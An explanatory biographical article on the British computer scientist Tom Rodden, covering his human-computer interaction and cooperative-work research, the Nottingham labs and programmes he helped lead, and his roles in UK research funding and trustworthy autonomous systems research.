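# Tom Rodden: from human-computer interaction research to UK government science adviser

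## Who is Tom Rodden, and what did he study at Lancaster?

Tom Rodden is a British computer scientist who studies how people use computers where they live and work. He received his doctorate from Lancaster University in 1990 and did his early research there. According to the University of Nottingham (2024), he moved there in 2001, where he helped run the Mixed Reality Laboratory, directed the Equator research programme and co-founded the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute. In 2016, Nottingham seconded him to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of UK research, as its deputy head. From January 2019 to September 2023, he was chief scientific adviser at DCMS, the UK culture department, which also ran digital policy for most of that time. In 2023, he became Nottingham's pro-vice-chancellor for research and knowledge exchange.

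Most of his work falls under three headings. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers. One example of good HCI is a cash machine that returns the card before it pays out the money, so that fewer customers leave without the card. Computer supported cooperative work (CSCW) is the study of how people work together and of the systems that might help them. One of its standard problems is that a shared calendar is little help in arranging a meeting if half the team never fills it in. Ubiquitous computing puts computers into everyday objects and places, such as a thermostat or a museum guide that reacts to where the visitor is standing. Andrews (2020), in *Three Nottingham experts announced as Fellows of the Academy of Social Sciences*, describes Rodden's later work in those terms, as a concern with what happens once computers leave the desktop.

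Ethnography is a research method that came to computing from the social sciences. Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues (1994) explain in *Cooperative Systems Design* that a social scientist spends a long period with a group and records in detail how its members do things, without a prepared list of questions. Suppose someone is designing a booking system for a doctor's surgery. If interviewed, the receptionist will describe the official procedure. A month spent watching her work might reveal that she quietly keeps two slots back every morning for patients who always ring late. She'd never think to mention this, and the new system would probably make it impossible.

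### Software engineering as teamwork

Rodden came to this work from software engineering. His doctoral thesis at Lancaster, *Supporting cooperation in software engineering environments* (1990), was about the collections of tools that programmers use to write, test and keep track of code. In 1991 he followed it with a survey of existing computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) systems, and he kept returning to the thesis topic. In *Environments for cooperative systems development* (1993), Sommerville and Rodden complained that software engineering environments had historically given little help to people working together, though teams nearly always write large programs. They examined how the tools helped and hindered cooperation, and proposed an architecture for a more cooperative environment.

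That is still a computer scientist's way into the problem, starting from the tools. The sociology came from elsewhere in the university.

### The air traffic control study

Sociologists from Lancaster and their collaborators had studied air traffic controllers in the late 1980s, before Rodden was involved. In *An Historical Reflection of Awareness in Collaboration*, Rittenbruch and McEwan (2009) count that study among the founding works on how colleagues keep track of one another, partly because it showed what goes wrong when new technology ignores how a team works. One of the sociologists, John Hughes, gave a paper on it at the first European CSCW conference, at Gatwick. Hughes recalls in *Of Ethnography, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies* that Rodden, a Lancaster colleague he had never met, told him there that the sociologists were already doing CSCW and that the two groups should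 get together. Hughes credits "a happy coincidence of amiable boozers" with bringing fieldwork and system design together more widely.

A second air traffic study followed, this time with computer scientists on the team. Its best-known product is the paper by Bentley, Hughes and colleagues (1992), *Ethnographically-informed systems design for air traffic control*. Its seven authors are listed alphabetically, so Rodden's position doesn't show how much he contributed. Hughes, Dave Randall and Dan Shapiro were the sociologists, and Randall did the observation. Richard Bentley, Rodden, Pete Sawyer and Ian Sommerville were the computer scientists, who questioned Randall and built the software.

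Randall watched five-person teams, each responsible for one sector of UK airspace. Radar gave them a flat picture of where aircraft were at that moment. They relied on flight progress strips to know what was coming next. These were paper slips showing a flight's number, route, height and expected times. A machine printed each strip 40 minutes before the aircraft was due in the sector, and an assistant slotted it into a holder whose colour showed the aircraft's heading. The controller placed it in a rack by hand and wrote on it every instruction given to the pilot.

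Sommerville and colleagues came to think that the strips did much more than hold data, although to an engineer they look like a paper database and an obvious thing to automate. Controllers kept up their picture of the sky by moving strips around the rack, since putting a new strip in its place drew their attention to that flight and its neighbours. Assistants caught mistakes as they filled the holders, such as a familiar flight number bound for the wrong airport or an arrival time that made no sense for that type of aircraft. Because the rack was in plain view, controllers could check each other's work without asking, and a supervisor walking round the room could see that a junior colleague was heading for trouble and help. Most of the team's communication was silent in this way. Earlier studies, which broke the work down into one person's separate tasks, had missed it.

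This led the team to break two rules that most interface designers would have endorsed. The first is that computers should take over repetitive jobs such as sorting. Sorting the strips automatically would have been easy, but it would have removed the moment at which the controller noticed the new flight. So in the team's prototype, the controller had to drag each electronic strip into position, and the computer only made room for it. The second rule is that users should be free to adjust the screen to their own taste. Controllers could switch between full and shortened strips to save space, but they couldn't otherwise customize the display, because colleagues can't read a display at a glance if everyone's looks different.

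The prototype went beyond the paper strips by colouring each strip's border automatically and checking for inconsistent flight data. An assistant still had to hand each strip to the controller, so that a person looked at it first.

I'd be wrong to present the sociologists and the engineers as agreed on what they had seen.

Sommerville and colleagues write that controllers build a "mental picture" of the airspace. Hughes is scathing about the related idea of a mental model, a plan in the head that the controller then carries out. He says controllers dealt with one practical task after another, delayed decisions where they could, and coordinated through what everybody in the room could see. Both views lead to much the same advice for designers, which is to let controllers keep handling the strips themselves.

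Turning observation into software was slow. *The Uses of Ethnography* (2008), an unsigned web posting of a text by the Lancaster group, describes the routine. After about four weeks of fieldwork, the programmers questioned the fieldworker in a long debriefing. They then worked on the prototype and sent him back with new questions. They repeated this cycle about four times, until further observation no longer seemed to change the design much.

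Language was one obstacle. The programmers wrote a short mathematical definition of an aircraft and said it gave the "semantics". This baffled the sociologists, for whom the meaning of a thing depends on who is looking at it and in what setting. They also balked when the programmers asked which features were critical and which could be left out, because they saw the work as a whole that made no sense in pieces. But every system has to leave something out, and the sociologists eventually accepted that they had to make such judgements. Hughes, Randall and Shapiro (1992) gave their side in *From ethnographic record to system design*, which discusses how far an ethnographer can act as a bridge between users and designers.

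The team also had more serious problems than vocabulary. Fieldwork was good at showing what the system must not disturb, but poor at suggesting what to build. Only the person who had written the field notes could interpret them. The team also hoped that the ethnographer could stand in for a controller when they tested the prototype. He found some fairly minor problems, but real controllers then found major defects. He had learned the social side of the job by watching, but not the technical side, which takes years of practice.

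The controllers liked the prototype, which is encouraging because they had disliked most earlier attempts at automation. But it was a research system with no radar simulator attached, and the team never meant it for live traffic. Sommerville and colleagues call conclusions from a single experiment tentative. The study strongly supports the view that fieldwork can uncover requirements that other methods miss, but it couldn't show whether a system built this way would do better in service.

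### Moving out from the control room

A control room is about the easiest place an ethnographer could ask for. There are few people, all in one room, with one obvious thing to look at. In *Moving out from the control room* (1994), Rodden, Hughes and their co-authors asked what happens elsewhere, and distinguished four ways of using fieldwork in design:

- Concurrent ethnography runs alongside the building of the system, as in the air traffic project.
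- "Quick and dirty" ethnography is a brief study that gives designers a general sense of a large setting.
- Evaluative ethnography checks design decisions that the team has already made.
- Re-examination goes back to earlier field studies for ideas before design begins.

*The Uses of Ethnography* presents "quick and dirty" ethnography as a rationalisation of a project that went wrong. The group wanted to build a tool for software engineers to record the reasons for their design choices, and planned to repeat the routine from its air traffic work. At one company, management cancelled a project the fieldworker was studying, and a team manager was unenthusiastic about letting him watch another. At a second site, about a hundred engineers were working on the electronics for a new version of an aircraft, far more than one observer could follow.

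He still learned that the original idea would not work. The tool needed everybody on a project to use it consistently, and engineers under that sort of pressure were not going to take on "yet another bloody tool". The failed study seems worthwhile, since it is much better to discover that nobody will use a tool before building it. The finding also bears directly on Rodden's thesis topic, because it suggests that software for cooperation can fail because of the effort it demands from busy people.

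The group admitted it had shown little so far, and called the case for ethnography in system design a promissory note. Hughes later said that sorting fieldwork into types was "little better than an act of cowardly desperation", a defence against the charge that studies of single workplaces don't generalise. That may be too harsh, since a design team with three weeks to spare needs to know what it can learn in that time. But the categories don't show that findings from one workplace apply to others. Getting findings across to developers also remained difficult, and Rodden co-wrote another paper on that problem, *Presenting ethnography in the requirements process* (1994), with Hughes, O'Brien and colleagues.

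### Focus, nimbus and awareness

The controllers coordinated by noticing each other. People who work through separate computers lose most of that awareness, and in *Populating the application* (1996), Rodden tried to restore some of it with a formal model.

He started from an existing model, the "spatial model", which came largely from a European project named COMIC that ran from 1992 to 1995. It was meant for virtual reality, where people and things have positions in a simulated space. Sandor, Bogdan and Bowers (1997) summarise it in *Aether*. Each object has an aura, a focus (the region it is attending to) and a nimbus (the region in which others can notice its presence or activity). Two objects can interact only if their auras meet. If they do, A's awareness of B in a given medium, such as sound or vision, is some function of A's focus and B's nimbus.

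Most office software does not simulate a space in which users have positions. A database or a document has parts and connections between them. Rodden replaced the simulated room with a graph, a set of objects joined by links, so that focus and nimbus became sets of objects. The model could then apply to shared databases and to workflow systems, which pass a piece of work from one person to the next.

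Take a report with six sections, each linked to the next, which Asha and Ben are editing together. Let each person's focus and nimbus both cover the section they are in and any section one link away. Asha is in section 2 and Ben in section 4:

- Asha's focus = {1, 2, 3}
- Ben's nimbus = {3, 4, 5}
- overlap = {3}

The simplest way to turn the overlap into a level of awareness is to count the sections in it. Here there is one, so Asha's editor might put a faint mark in the margin to show that someone is working nearby. If she moves to section 3, her focus becomes {2, 3, 4}, the overlap grows to two sections, and the editor might show her Ben's cursor.

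Two people needn't be equally aware of each other. If Asha is back in section 2 and Ben narrows his focus to section 4 to concentrate, he sees nothing of her, because her nimbus is {1, 2, 3}. She still sees his faint mark, because his nimbus hasn't changed. To be invisible, he would have to shrink his nimbus too.

The graph becomes useful when Ben moves to section 6. His nimbus is now {5, 6} and Asha's focus is {1, 2, 3}, so neither is aware of the other. Suppose, though, that section 6 contains a budget table that uses figures from section 2, and the document records this as a link. Asha's focus grows to {1, 2, 3, 6} and Ben's nimbus to {2, 5, 6}, so the overlap is {2, 6}. Although they are four sections apart, they ought to know about each other because a change to Asha's figures will affect Ben's table.

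Neither of them has had to type a message about what they are doing. Dourish and Bellotti had argued for this approach in *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, after studying people who used a shared editor. They found that systems that rely on separate, deliberate announcements penalise whoever has to make them, and that people can pick up much of what they need from the shared document itself.

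The model leaves the designer to decide what counts as a link and how far focus and nimbus should reach. Sandor and colleagues took up Rodden's idea of a network but argued that the formula omitted whatever lies between the two people. They compare it to fog, which dims light and sound passing through it. In the example, a locked section between Asha and Ben might reasonably weaken their awareness of each other, but counting the overlap doesn't include that effect.

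### Honours

Rodden's first honours came from computing bodies. He writes in *About Me* that he was elected in 2009 to the SIGCHI Academy, an honorary group of HCI researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society. The ACM made him a Fellow in its 2014 class for contributions to ubiquitous computing and CSCW, according to the University of Nottingham's *Prof. Tom Rodden named Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Fellow* (2015).

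The Royal Academy of Engineering elected him a Fellow in 2018. Its citation, *Professor Thomas Rodden FREng*, credits him with developing methods that are now a standard part of designing interactive systems, including ethnographic studies and "in the wild" prototyping, or trying out early versions in real settings. It adds that he oversaw their use in fields including air traffic control, banking, tourism and disaster response. The credit for ethnography needs some qualification, because Hughes and his fellow sociologists were studying air traffic controllers before they worked with Rodden. He and his computing colleagues helped join that fieldwork to the building of software, which Sommerville and colleagues believed nobody had done before.

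In 2020 he became a Fellow of the Academy of Social Sciences, an unusual distinction for a computer scientist. He was one of 51 new Fellows that spring, and Andrews reports that the group was chosen for contributions to research and to the use of social science in policy, education, society and the economy. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, elected him in May 2024. In its announcement, the University of Nottingham stresses his "human centred approach to computing" and his use of several disciplines to study how people deal with digital technology and personal data.

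Rodden received a CBE, a senior rank in the British honours system, in the 2025 New Year Honours. The citation, which the Royal Academy of Engineering reprinted, is "for services to Science, to Technology and to Academia" and lists him as a professor of computing and a former chief scientific adviser at the culture department.

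## What did he build and lead at Nottingham?

When Rodden moved from Lancaster to Nottingham in 2001, he already knew the work going on there. Steve Benford, a Nottingham computer scientist, had helped devise the spatial model of focus and nimbus that Rodden adapted for shared documents. Benford had since co-founded the Mixed Reality Laboratory, whose researchers combine physical places with digital ones. In one of the lab's games, some players run through a city's streets while others play online.

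### The Mixed Reality Laboratory

The Mixed Reality Laboratory opened in 1999 with £1.2 million of funding and spent another £1 million on its facilities in 2005. The University of Nottingham's *Mixed Reality Laboratory* describes a studio shared by more than fifty computer scientists, psychologists, sociologists, engineers, architects and artists. A later staff profile from the university, *Pro-Vice-Chancellor, Research & Knowledge Exchange*, gives the number as more than 70.

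Its researchers build a prototype quickly, let people try it and study what happens, using methods that range from ethnography to simulator experiments. The air traffic project had worked in the opposite order, starting with fieldwork. At Nottingham, fieldworkers often studied how people used the prototype in public.

Rodden helped run the laboratory, but he probably didn't co-found it. The University of Nottingham's *Steve Benford* names Benford as a co-founder. The artists' group Blast Theory dates its first work with the laboratory, *Desert Rain*, to 1999, when Rodden was still at Lancaster. He might have helped from a distance, but the university doesn't claim this in its profile of him, which calls him a "leading member". Rodden describes himself as co-director, and REPHRAIN, a UK research centre on online privacy and harm, wrote during his years at DCMS that he co-led the laboratory.

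### Equator

From 2000 to 2007, EPSRC funded Equator, a programme of research into how to combine physical and digital activity in everyday life. Nottingham led the programme, in partnership with Bristol, Glasgow, Lancaster, Southampton, Sussex, University College London and the Royal College of Art. The university gives the budget as £10 million on the laboratory's page and £10.5 million in *Transforming Theatre, Games and Television*, written for a national research assessment. Rodden's early Nottingham staff page lists him as director from 2001, so he took over a programme that had already begun, and other people produced much of its work.

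The best-known example is *Can You See Me Now?*, a game that the laboratory and Blast Theory first staged in 2001. Members of the public played online, moving through a virtual model of a city. Performers tried to catch them by running through the real streets with handheld computers and GPS receivers, which placed the performers in the same model. A player was out when a runner got within about five metres of their virtual position. Players could hear the runners talking to each other by radio, so they could take advantage of a steep hill or a busy road. The university's account mistakenly has the online players chasing the performers.

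Benford, Andy Crabtree and seven colleagues, three of them from Blast Theory, studied the game in two cities and published the main paper in 2006. Rodden was not a co-author. GPS is unreliable between tall buildings, and the wireless network had gaps, so a runner's position could freeze or jump. Most online players never noticed, but some took the jumps for a fault, others thought they were part of the game, and a few learned to exploit them. The runners and the technical crew knew about the problem and constantly worked to manage it, for instance by warning each other which streets had poor reception.

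The authors advised designers to stop treating such failures as bugs that better equipment would soon remove. They set out five ways of dealing with them:

- Remove the uncertainty, for example by playing only where reception is good.
- Hide it from the people taking part.
- Manage it, with a crew who step in when something fails.
- Reveal it, by showing people where the system is and isn't working.
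- Exploit it, by making the gaps part of the game.

According to the university, what the team learned about GPS fundamentally changed Blast Theory's later productions. Positioning is much better now, but the advice still applies to any system that acts on unreliable sensors.

Rodden did co-write an earlier paper on the same game, *Orchestrating a mixed reality game 'on the ground'* (2004), with Crabtree, Benford and others. It continues the approach of the air traffic study by examining how a team coordinates, here by radio, to keep a complicated operation going.

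*Lessons from the Lighthouse* (Barry Brown, Ian MacColl and colleagues, 2003) describes a Glasgow-led Equator project that dealt with awareness more directly. Three friends visited an exhibition on the architect Charles Rennie Mackintosh together, though only one was in the gallery, carrying a handheld computer that tracked that visitor's position. The second walked through a virtual reality version of the room, and the third followed on a web page with a map. All three could talk to each other and see where the others were.

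The team tried this with 34 people, who found their way around together, discussed the exhibits and kept much of what makes a museum visit sociable. Knowing where a friend was standing made it much easier to work out what the friend was talking about, as Rodden's model of awareness would predict. The trial took place in one gallery, so it can't show how well the system would work in a crowded museum or for strangers.

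Rodden himself co-wrote two later papers from the work with artists, and both won best paper awards at CHI, the main HCI conference. The first, *From interaction to trajectories* (2009), by Benford, Gabriella Giannachi, Boriana Koleva and Rodden, describes an experience as a journey through places, times, roles and devices. It distinguishes the route an experience's creator planned from the route a participant takes. Designers can then look for points where participants are likely to leave the planned route, such as a handover from a phone to a live performer, and plan how to bring them back. The university reports that the BBC's user experience group adopted the idea for a project involving over 100 designers.

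The second paper, *Uncomfortable interactions* (2012), argued that designers can use discomfort deliberately. One of its cases was *Ulrike and Eamon Compliant*, a Blast Theory work in which participants walked through a city in the role of a terrorist and then faced an interview about political violence. The argument was unusual in a field that mostly tries to make things easier. Deliberate discomfort also raises an ethical problem, because participants can't properly agree to something they haven't been warned about, but telling them exactly what will happen may change the experience.

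### How buildings change

Rodden's interest in homes went back to Lancaster. A University of Nottingham publication list includes *At Home with the Technology* (1999), an ethnographic study of a trial of television set-top boxes that he wrote with Jon O'Brien, Mark Rouncefield and John Hughes. A home is a harder setting for technology than a control room because people there have no formal roles, disagree about what the living room is for, and have no engineer nearby.

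In *The evolution of buildings and implications for the design of ubiquitous domestic environments* (2003), Rodden and Benford started from a simple observation: hardly anyone gets to design a smart home from scratch. Most people live in old houses and change them a bit at a time. They borrowed a scheme from the writer Stewart Brand, who divides a building into six layers that change at different speeds:

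- Site: the plot of land, which outlasts the building.
- Structure: the foundations and load-bearing parts, which last from decades to centuries.
- Skin: the outside surfaces, which owners replace every 20 years or so.
- Services: wiring, plumbing and heating, which wear out in roughly 7 to 15 years.
- Space plan: the interior layout, including walls and doors.
- Stuff: furniture and belongings, which people move all the time.

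Rodden and Benford pointed out that computing researchers had concentrated on the "stuff" layer, building clever appliances, furniture and household objects, although many of these would depend on the slower layers. Different people also control different layers. A tenant can buy a lamp but probably can't rewire the house, and an electrician may make decisions that the family lives with for ten years.

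Suppose a family buys a heating controller. In the shop, it counts as "stuff". Once an installer wires it into the boiler, it becomes part of "services", and the family will expect it to last as long as the boiler does. If the manufacturer shuts down its servers after five years, the family will have a broken part they can't repair.

The paper's argument rests on a theory of buildings, with no experiment, and Brand's lifetimes are rough averages. I still find it persuasive because, whatever the exact numbers, a product that changes every few years will cause trouble if it is built into something that changes every few decades.

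Rodden and his colleagues then tried to give residents more control. *Playing with the Bits* (2003), by Jan Humble, Crabtree, Rodden and others, presented a tablet editor that showed each device or service in the home as a jigsaw piece. A resident could join the doorbell piece to a camera piece and then to a screen piece to see who was at the door, and later separate them to use the camera for something else. Rodden was first author of a follow-up in 2004.

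The team developed the idea with householders, using mock-ups before the working software. The jigsaw made it obvious which things could connect, but it kept things simple by limiting what people could express. Although a chain of three pieces is easy to read, a rule such as "show me the camera only if I'm upstairs and the baby is asleep" is much harder to fit into a row of pieces, and people quickly want rules like that.

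### Being Human

In 2008, Microsoft Research published *Being Human: Human-Computer Interaction in the Year 2020*, which Rodden edited with Richard Harper, Yvonne Rogers and Abigail Sellen. The report grew out of a meeting of researchers in Spain the year before.

The editors identified five changes in how people live with computers. The boundary between person and machine was becoming less clear as computers moved into clothes, buildings and bodies. People were coming to depend on technology, and were almost always connected to each other. Digital records made it harder for anything to be forgotten. More people were using computers to make things, instead of mostly consuming what others made.

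They thought HCI's usual methods could not cope with this. Researchers typically studied users, designed something, built it and evaluated it, often by asking whether people could complete a task quickly and without mistakes. *Being Human* proposed adding a first stage, in which researchers work out which human values are at stake and which the design should serve. Philosophers, artists and social scientists would contribute to that stage alongside computer scientists.

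A usability test of a phone that tells parents where their child is can show whether the parents can read the map, but not whether a 14-year-old should be able to turn the tracking off. The answer affects what the team should build, so deciding after the product is finished is likely to be expensive.

The weak point is that agreeing to discuss values doesn't tell anyone how to choose between them. The parents want safety, the teenager wants privacy, and the company funding the phone wants sales. The editors were right that designers make such choices whether or not they discuss them. But an extra stage in the research process has little effect if the people who run it can't overrule the people who fund the product.

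### Horizon

Horizon Digital Economy Research gave Nottingham a much larger programme on one of these problems, the use of personal data. UK research councils funded it to study how companies and public bodies could build services from the data that phones and other devices collect, while leaving people with privacy and some control. Horizon's *About us* gives the institute's founding date as 2009 and describes a research hub with a doctoral training centre.

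The hub's three main grants were £12.6 million for 2009 to 2015 and about £4.1 million for each of the next two five-year phases. They total £20.7 million, excluding separate funding for doctoral training. These figures come from Horizon Digital Economy Research's *A Celebration of 15 Years* (2025), which dates the first grant from 1 October 2009. The university has also given 2008 as the founding year.

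Horizon worked with over 200 outside partners, including companies, regulators and charities. Its academic partners changed over time. An early description of its projects lists Brunel, Cambridge, Exeter, Glasgow, Imperial and Strathclyde. Its researchers' inventions included a system for placing personal memories on a timeline of public events, which they explored for dementia care, and a snack bowl that used a simple game to control whose turn it was to eat. By October 2025, the institute counted 1,524 publications and more than 190 doctoral graduates. Its last grant ended in December 2025, but the final doctoral students are due to finish in 2029.

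Rodden's title at Horizon varies with the source:

- In July 2015, Derek McAuley was the director, and the university named Rodden as one of four professors leading the centre, in the University of Nottingham's *University shares £23m investment in 'Digital Britain'* (2015).
- On his own undated page, Rodden calls himself deputy director. He mentions his ACM fellowship but not his 2016 move to EPSRC, so he probably wrote it in 2015 or early 2016.
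- In October 2023, the university said that he "founded and previously co-directed" Horizon, in the University of Nottingham's *Welcome to Professor Tom Rodden, new Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research and Knowledge Exchange* (2023).
- In 2025, the institute called him a "former founding academic and Director" in Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Professor Tom Rodden Receives CBE in New Year Honours*.

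Rodden was clearly one of Horizon's founders and part of its leadership. Calling him "director" may be loose wording or may refer to Horizon's early days, but it would be wrong for 2015. McAuley also deserves the credit for one of Horizon's main contributions to policy, because he sat on the Furman panel, which advised the government on competition in digital markets.

### Consent and personal data

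Ewa Luger, a doctoral student at Horizon, worked with Rodden on whether customers' agreement to the collection of their personal data means much. Companies usually cite that agreement to justify collecting the data. Luger later became a professor at Edinburgh, the first of Horizon's doctoral students to reach that rank.

In *Consent for all* (2013), Luger, Stuart Moran and Rodden examined the terms and conditions of UK energy suppliers. Energy is a good test because nearly every household needs it, including households where nobody reads well. They measured the documents with SMOG, a standard formula for estimating how much education a reader needs. In its simple form, you take 30 sentences, count the words with three or more syllables, and calculate:

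grade = 3 + √(number of long words)

The grade roughly corresponds to years of American schooling. Suppose 30 sentences of a contract contain 144 long words. The square root is 12, so the grade is 15, or about three years of university. To bring the contract down to grade 9, the company would have to cut the long words to 36, a quarter of the original. Replacing a few awkward phrases would barely change the score.

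The suppliers' terms were far harder to read than a functionally literate adult could be expected to manage. The authors were particularly worried about companies that simplify their websites but not their contracts. A customer who finds the site easy may be more willing to click "agree" without knowing how difficult the contract is. They built a browser plug-in that scored a document's difficulty and compared it with well-known books, so that people could at least see how hard it was to read.

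SMOG is a crude measure. It counts "electricity" as a long word, although every customer knows it, and "lien" as a short one. A contract that is easy to read can also be unfair. But a high score is decent evidence that many customers can't follow what they are signing. Although the plug-in doesn't give them a better contract, it reveals this problem without anyone having to read the contract first.

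Rewriting the terms wouldn't help much where there is no screen to show them on. Luger and Rodden examined this problem in *An informed view on consent for UbiComp* (2013), using earlier research and interviews with experts. A sensor in a room may record a visitor who has never seen the terms. Even the owner, who has seen them, can't easily predict what a company will infer in two years from data that looks harmless today. Luger and Rodden argued that designers should support consent as a continuing process rather than a single moment, so that people can find out what a system is doing and change their minds.

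If a smart speaker starts using recordings for a new purpose, for example, its owner should get a real choice at that point, and refusing shouldn't disable the whole device. But people already click through cookie notices without reading them, and more requests could make that worse. So the proposal depends on asking only at the few moments when something important changes, and somebody has to decide which those are.

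Designers also need to know what the law requires of them. For *Playing the Legal Card* (2015), Luger, Lachlan Urquhart, Rodden and Michael Golembewski turned proposed European data protection rules into a pack of cards and tried them with teams of designers. A card might give a team a duty, such as getting explicit consent, and the team had to work out how its product would comply. The designers wanted to protect users but often knew little about the rules, which suggests that lack of knowledge is a bigger problem than lack of goodwill, at least among designers willing to join a research workshop.

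### Return to Nottingham

Rodden returned to the university from government and became its Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research and Knowledge Exchange on 2 October 2023. He took charge of its research portfolio and strategy, and became chair of the company that manages its spinouts. He did this work on a difficult budget. By April 2025, he was writing to staff about Nottingham's commitment to research while the university proposed to cut its workforce. The University of Nottingham's *University Executive Board Minutes* (2026) show that he was in the post on 3 February 2026, when the board heard that research income was below target, partly because of problems in recording what projects had spent.

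Rodden also chairs Main Panel B for the 2029 Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic assessment of research at UK universities. The panel oversees the assessment of earth sciences, chemistry, physics, mathematics, computer science and engineering. REF results guide about £2 billion of public funding a year, according to Ounsworth (2024) in *Research England appoints Professor Tom Rodden to key role*. REF 2029's *Main Panel B* still listed him as chair on 1 June 2026.

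The two jobs create a potential conflict of interest, because he took on Nottingham's preparations for the same exercise in which he chairs a panel. This problem is familiar in the REF, which draws its panels largely from the universities under assessment. In the 2021 exercise, panel members had to stay out of decisions about their own institutions.

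## What part has he played in UK research on trustworthy AI?

In his work on air traffic control, Rodden had studied how team members share out a job and keep track of each other. In *Human-Agent Collectives*, Jennings, Moreau and colleagues (2014) consider the same problem for teams that include software. Rodden was one of the seven authors, who were listed alphabetically, and the one who helped run an HCI laboratory. Four of the others worked at Southampton, mostly on software agents.

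### Teams of people and software

An agent here is a program that acts towards a goal without waiting for instructions. A human-agent collective is a group of people and agents who work together for a while, with control passing between them as circumstances change. Earlier systems combined people and software, but their designers usually fixed in advance who was in charge.

The paper's main example is the aftermath of a natural disaster, when rescue teams, aid organisations and local people all need to know where help is most urgent. Some have drones, and others have built their own sensors. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, people in Japan set up more than 500 Geiger counters within two weeks. At the start of each day, everyone registers their equipment and the tasks they would like to do, such as searching the area around a school. A person or an agent then proposes a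 plan. The rescuers can accept it, adjust it or object that it omits something important, and the agents recalculate until everyone agrees.

The rescuers might then send drones to photograph a district, with instructions not to disturb anyone until they have finished. The drones can interrupt sooner if they find something urgent. If a drone can't manoeuvre into a tight space to photograph a building, it requests help and a person takes over. Later, with hundreds of people in the field, the coordinators may have to leave most of the planning to agents, but step in when the agents misjudge how tired a digging crew is. Jennings and colleagues call this changing division of control flexible autonomy.

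The teams also have to change as people tire and drones run out of power. Agile teaming means forming a suitable group quickly and breaking it up when the job is done. This is hard partly because n participants can form 2ⁿ − 1 different teams, which is 1,023 for ten participants and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Programmers can simplify the problem because most participants deal directly with only a few others, but by 2014 such methods had worked with only tens of participants. Many also assumed complete information about everyone's abilities and needs. People may also dislike being moved around, since they tend to want a stable team they can trust.

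After a few days, local volunteers may lose interest or work only in their own neighbourhoods. The paper suggests rewarding people who recruit friends, take on urgent jobs elsewhere or report accurately how urgent a job is. It calls this incentive engineering and admits that it is unpredictable. One team won the Red Balloon Challenge, an American contest to find balloons, by paying people both for finding balloons and for recruiting others. Essentially the same scheme attracted very few volunteers to a project that relied mostly on people's wish to save heart attack patients.

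The remaining part is provenance, a record of where information came from, who or what produced it, and how. Suppose a home-made sensor reports high radiation near the school and an agent sends the rescuers another way. If the sensor turns out to be faulty, the record should show every decision that relied on its readings. But people don't log everything they do, and a complete record may be too detailed for anyone to follow.

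Some of the paper's ideas seem to reflect Rodden's influence. It argues that agents should show people what they are doing and why, which recalls his model of awareness in shared documents. It also rejects treating a single click on a long set of terms as consent, a position he and Luger had taken the year before.

The article is a research agenda that calls for such collectives to be built and tested in realistic settings. It leaves open the important question of when people need to be in control and when software should override them.

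### At the research council

In April 2016 Rodden became deputy chief executive of EPSRC, which had funded a project on human-agent collectives. His title changed to deputy executive chair in April 2018, and he left in January 2019. According to his government biography, *Professor Tom Rodden*, he was responsible for research strategy and was also the UKRI lead for AI and e-infrastructure, meaning the computers, networks and data stores that researchers share. UKRI only began work in April 2018, so he can't have held that role for much more than nine months.

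That same April, the government published its AI Sector Deal, a package of public and private investment. UKRI announced new centres for training doctoral students in AI in February 2019, just after he left. Someone with his responsibilities would probably have worked on both, but neither the government's biography nor the University of Nottingham's credits him with any particular AI programme. He deserves some credit for the council's AI strategy in those years, but it would be an exaggeration to call any one programme his, because ministers, officials and panels of academics also influence such decisions.

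### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

In June 2020, UKRI announced £33 million for research into trustworthy autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, drones and software that makes decisions with little human control. The programme had started as one of EPSRC's "Big Ideas". Rodden might have worked on it before he left EPSRC, but the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) doesn't mention him.

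The TAS Hub, the centre of the programme, received £12 million. Southampton led it, with Nottingham and King's College London as partners. According to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*, it ran from September 2020 to August 2024, and King's share was about £2.2 million. More than 60 outside organisations took part, including the BBC, Boeing, Microsoft Research and DCMS, where Rodden was then chief scientific adviser.

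Separate research groups, called nodes, each worked on one basic problem. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems projects*, from Controls, Drives & Automation, lists several, including one on functionality, led by Shane Windsor at Bristol, and one on governance and regulation. UKRI had planned seven nodes, but *Centre for trustworthy autonomous systems*, a later account from the lead university, Southampton, gives the number as six.

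The Hub wanted autonomous systems to be "trustworthy in principle" and "trusted in practice". According to Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a system is trustworthy in principle if it passes objective checks, such as safety tests and certification, while trust in practice depends on the opinions of users, industry and the public.

People's trust in a system can easily be out of step with its reliability. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions a robot that reportedly removed gallbladders from pigs with complete accuracy and no human control, but the public's response was "Not yet". A chatbot, by contrast, can write so fluently that people believe its mistakes.

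The distinction is useful, but the Hub's second aim carries a risk. Horizon introduces the project with the examples of genetically modified crops and fracking, where public opinion had dramatic effects on whole industries. Derek McAuley, who led Nottingham's part of the Hub, said that society would benefit from autonomous systems only if people adopted them. That's true, but researchers who want people to adopt a technology may come to treat doubts about it as an obstacle, even when the doubts are right. It would be better to aim for trust that matches how reliable the system is.

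Rodden's connection with the Hub seems to be mainly that his former co-authors and Nottingham colleagues ran it. Sarvapali Ramchurn of Southampton, one of his co-authors on the 2014 article, was its director, and another co-author, Luc Moreau, led the work at King's. Joel Fischer of Nottingham was research director and Kate Devlin of King's was director for advocacy and engagement, according to RAi UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024), which lists no Hub post for Rodden. The Mixed Reality Laboratory's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* (2020) names Fischer as the contact. Rodden may have been an investigator on the grant, but he held none of the Hub's leading posts and was at DCMS for its first three years.

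The Hub funded some quite small studies. Schneiders's *Selected projects* describes a £14,000 study of whether laypeople and legal experts trust and rely on legal advice from a language model. Another, the artist-led *Cat Royale*, used an autonomous system with people in the loop to explore how such technology affects the welfare of animals and humans. In a third, DAISY, researchers from York and Southampton worked with hospitals in Yorkshire on a prototype robot to help assess patients arriving at accident and emergency, hoping to shorten waiting times and reduce doctors' workload. RAi UK's 2025 white paper describes the prototype but doesn't report whether it achieved either aim.

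### Lessons from the Hub

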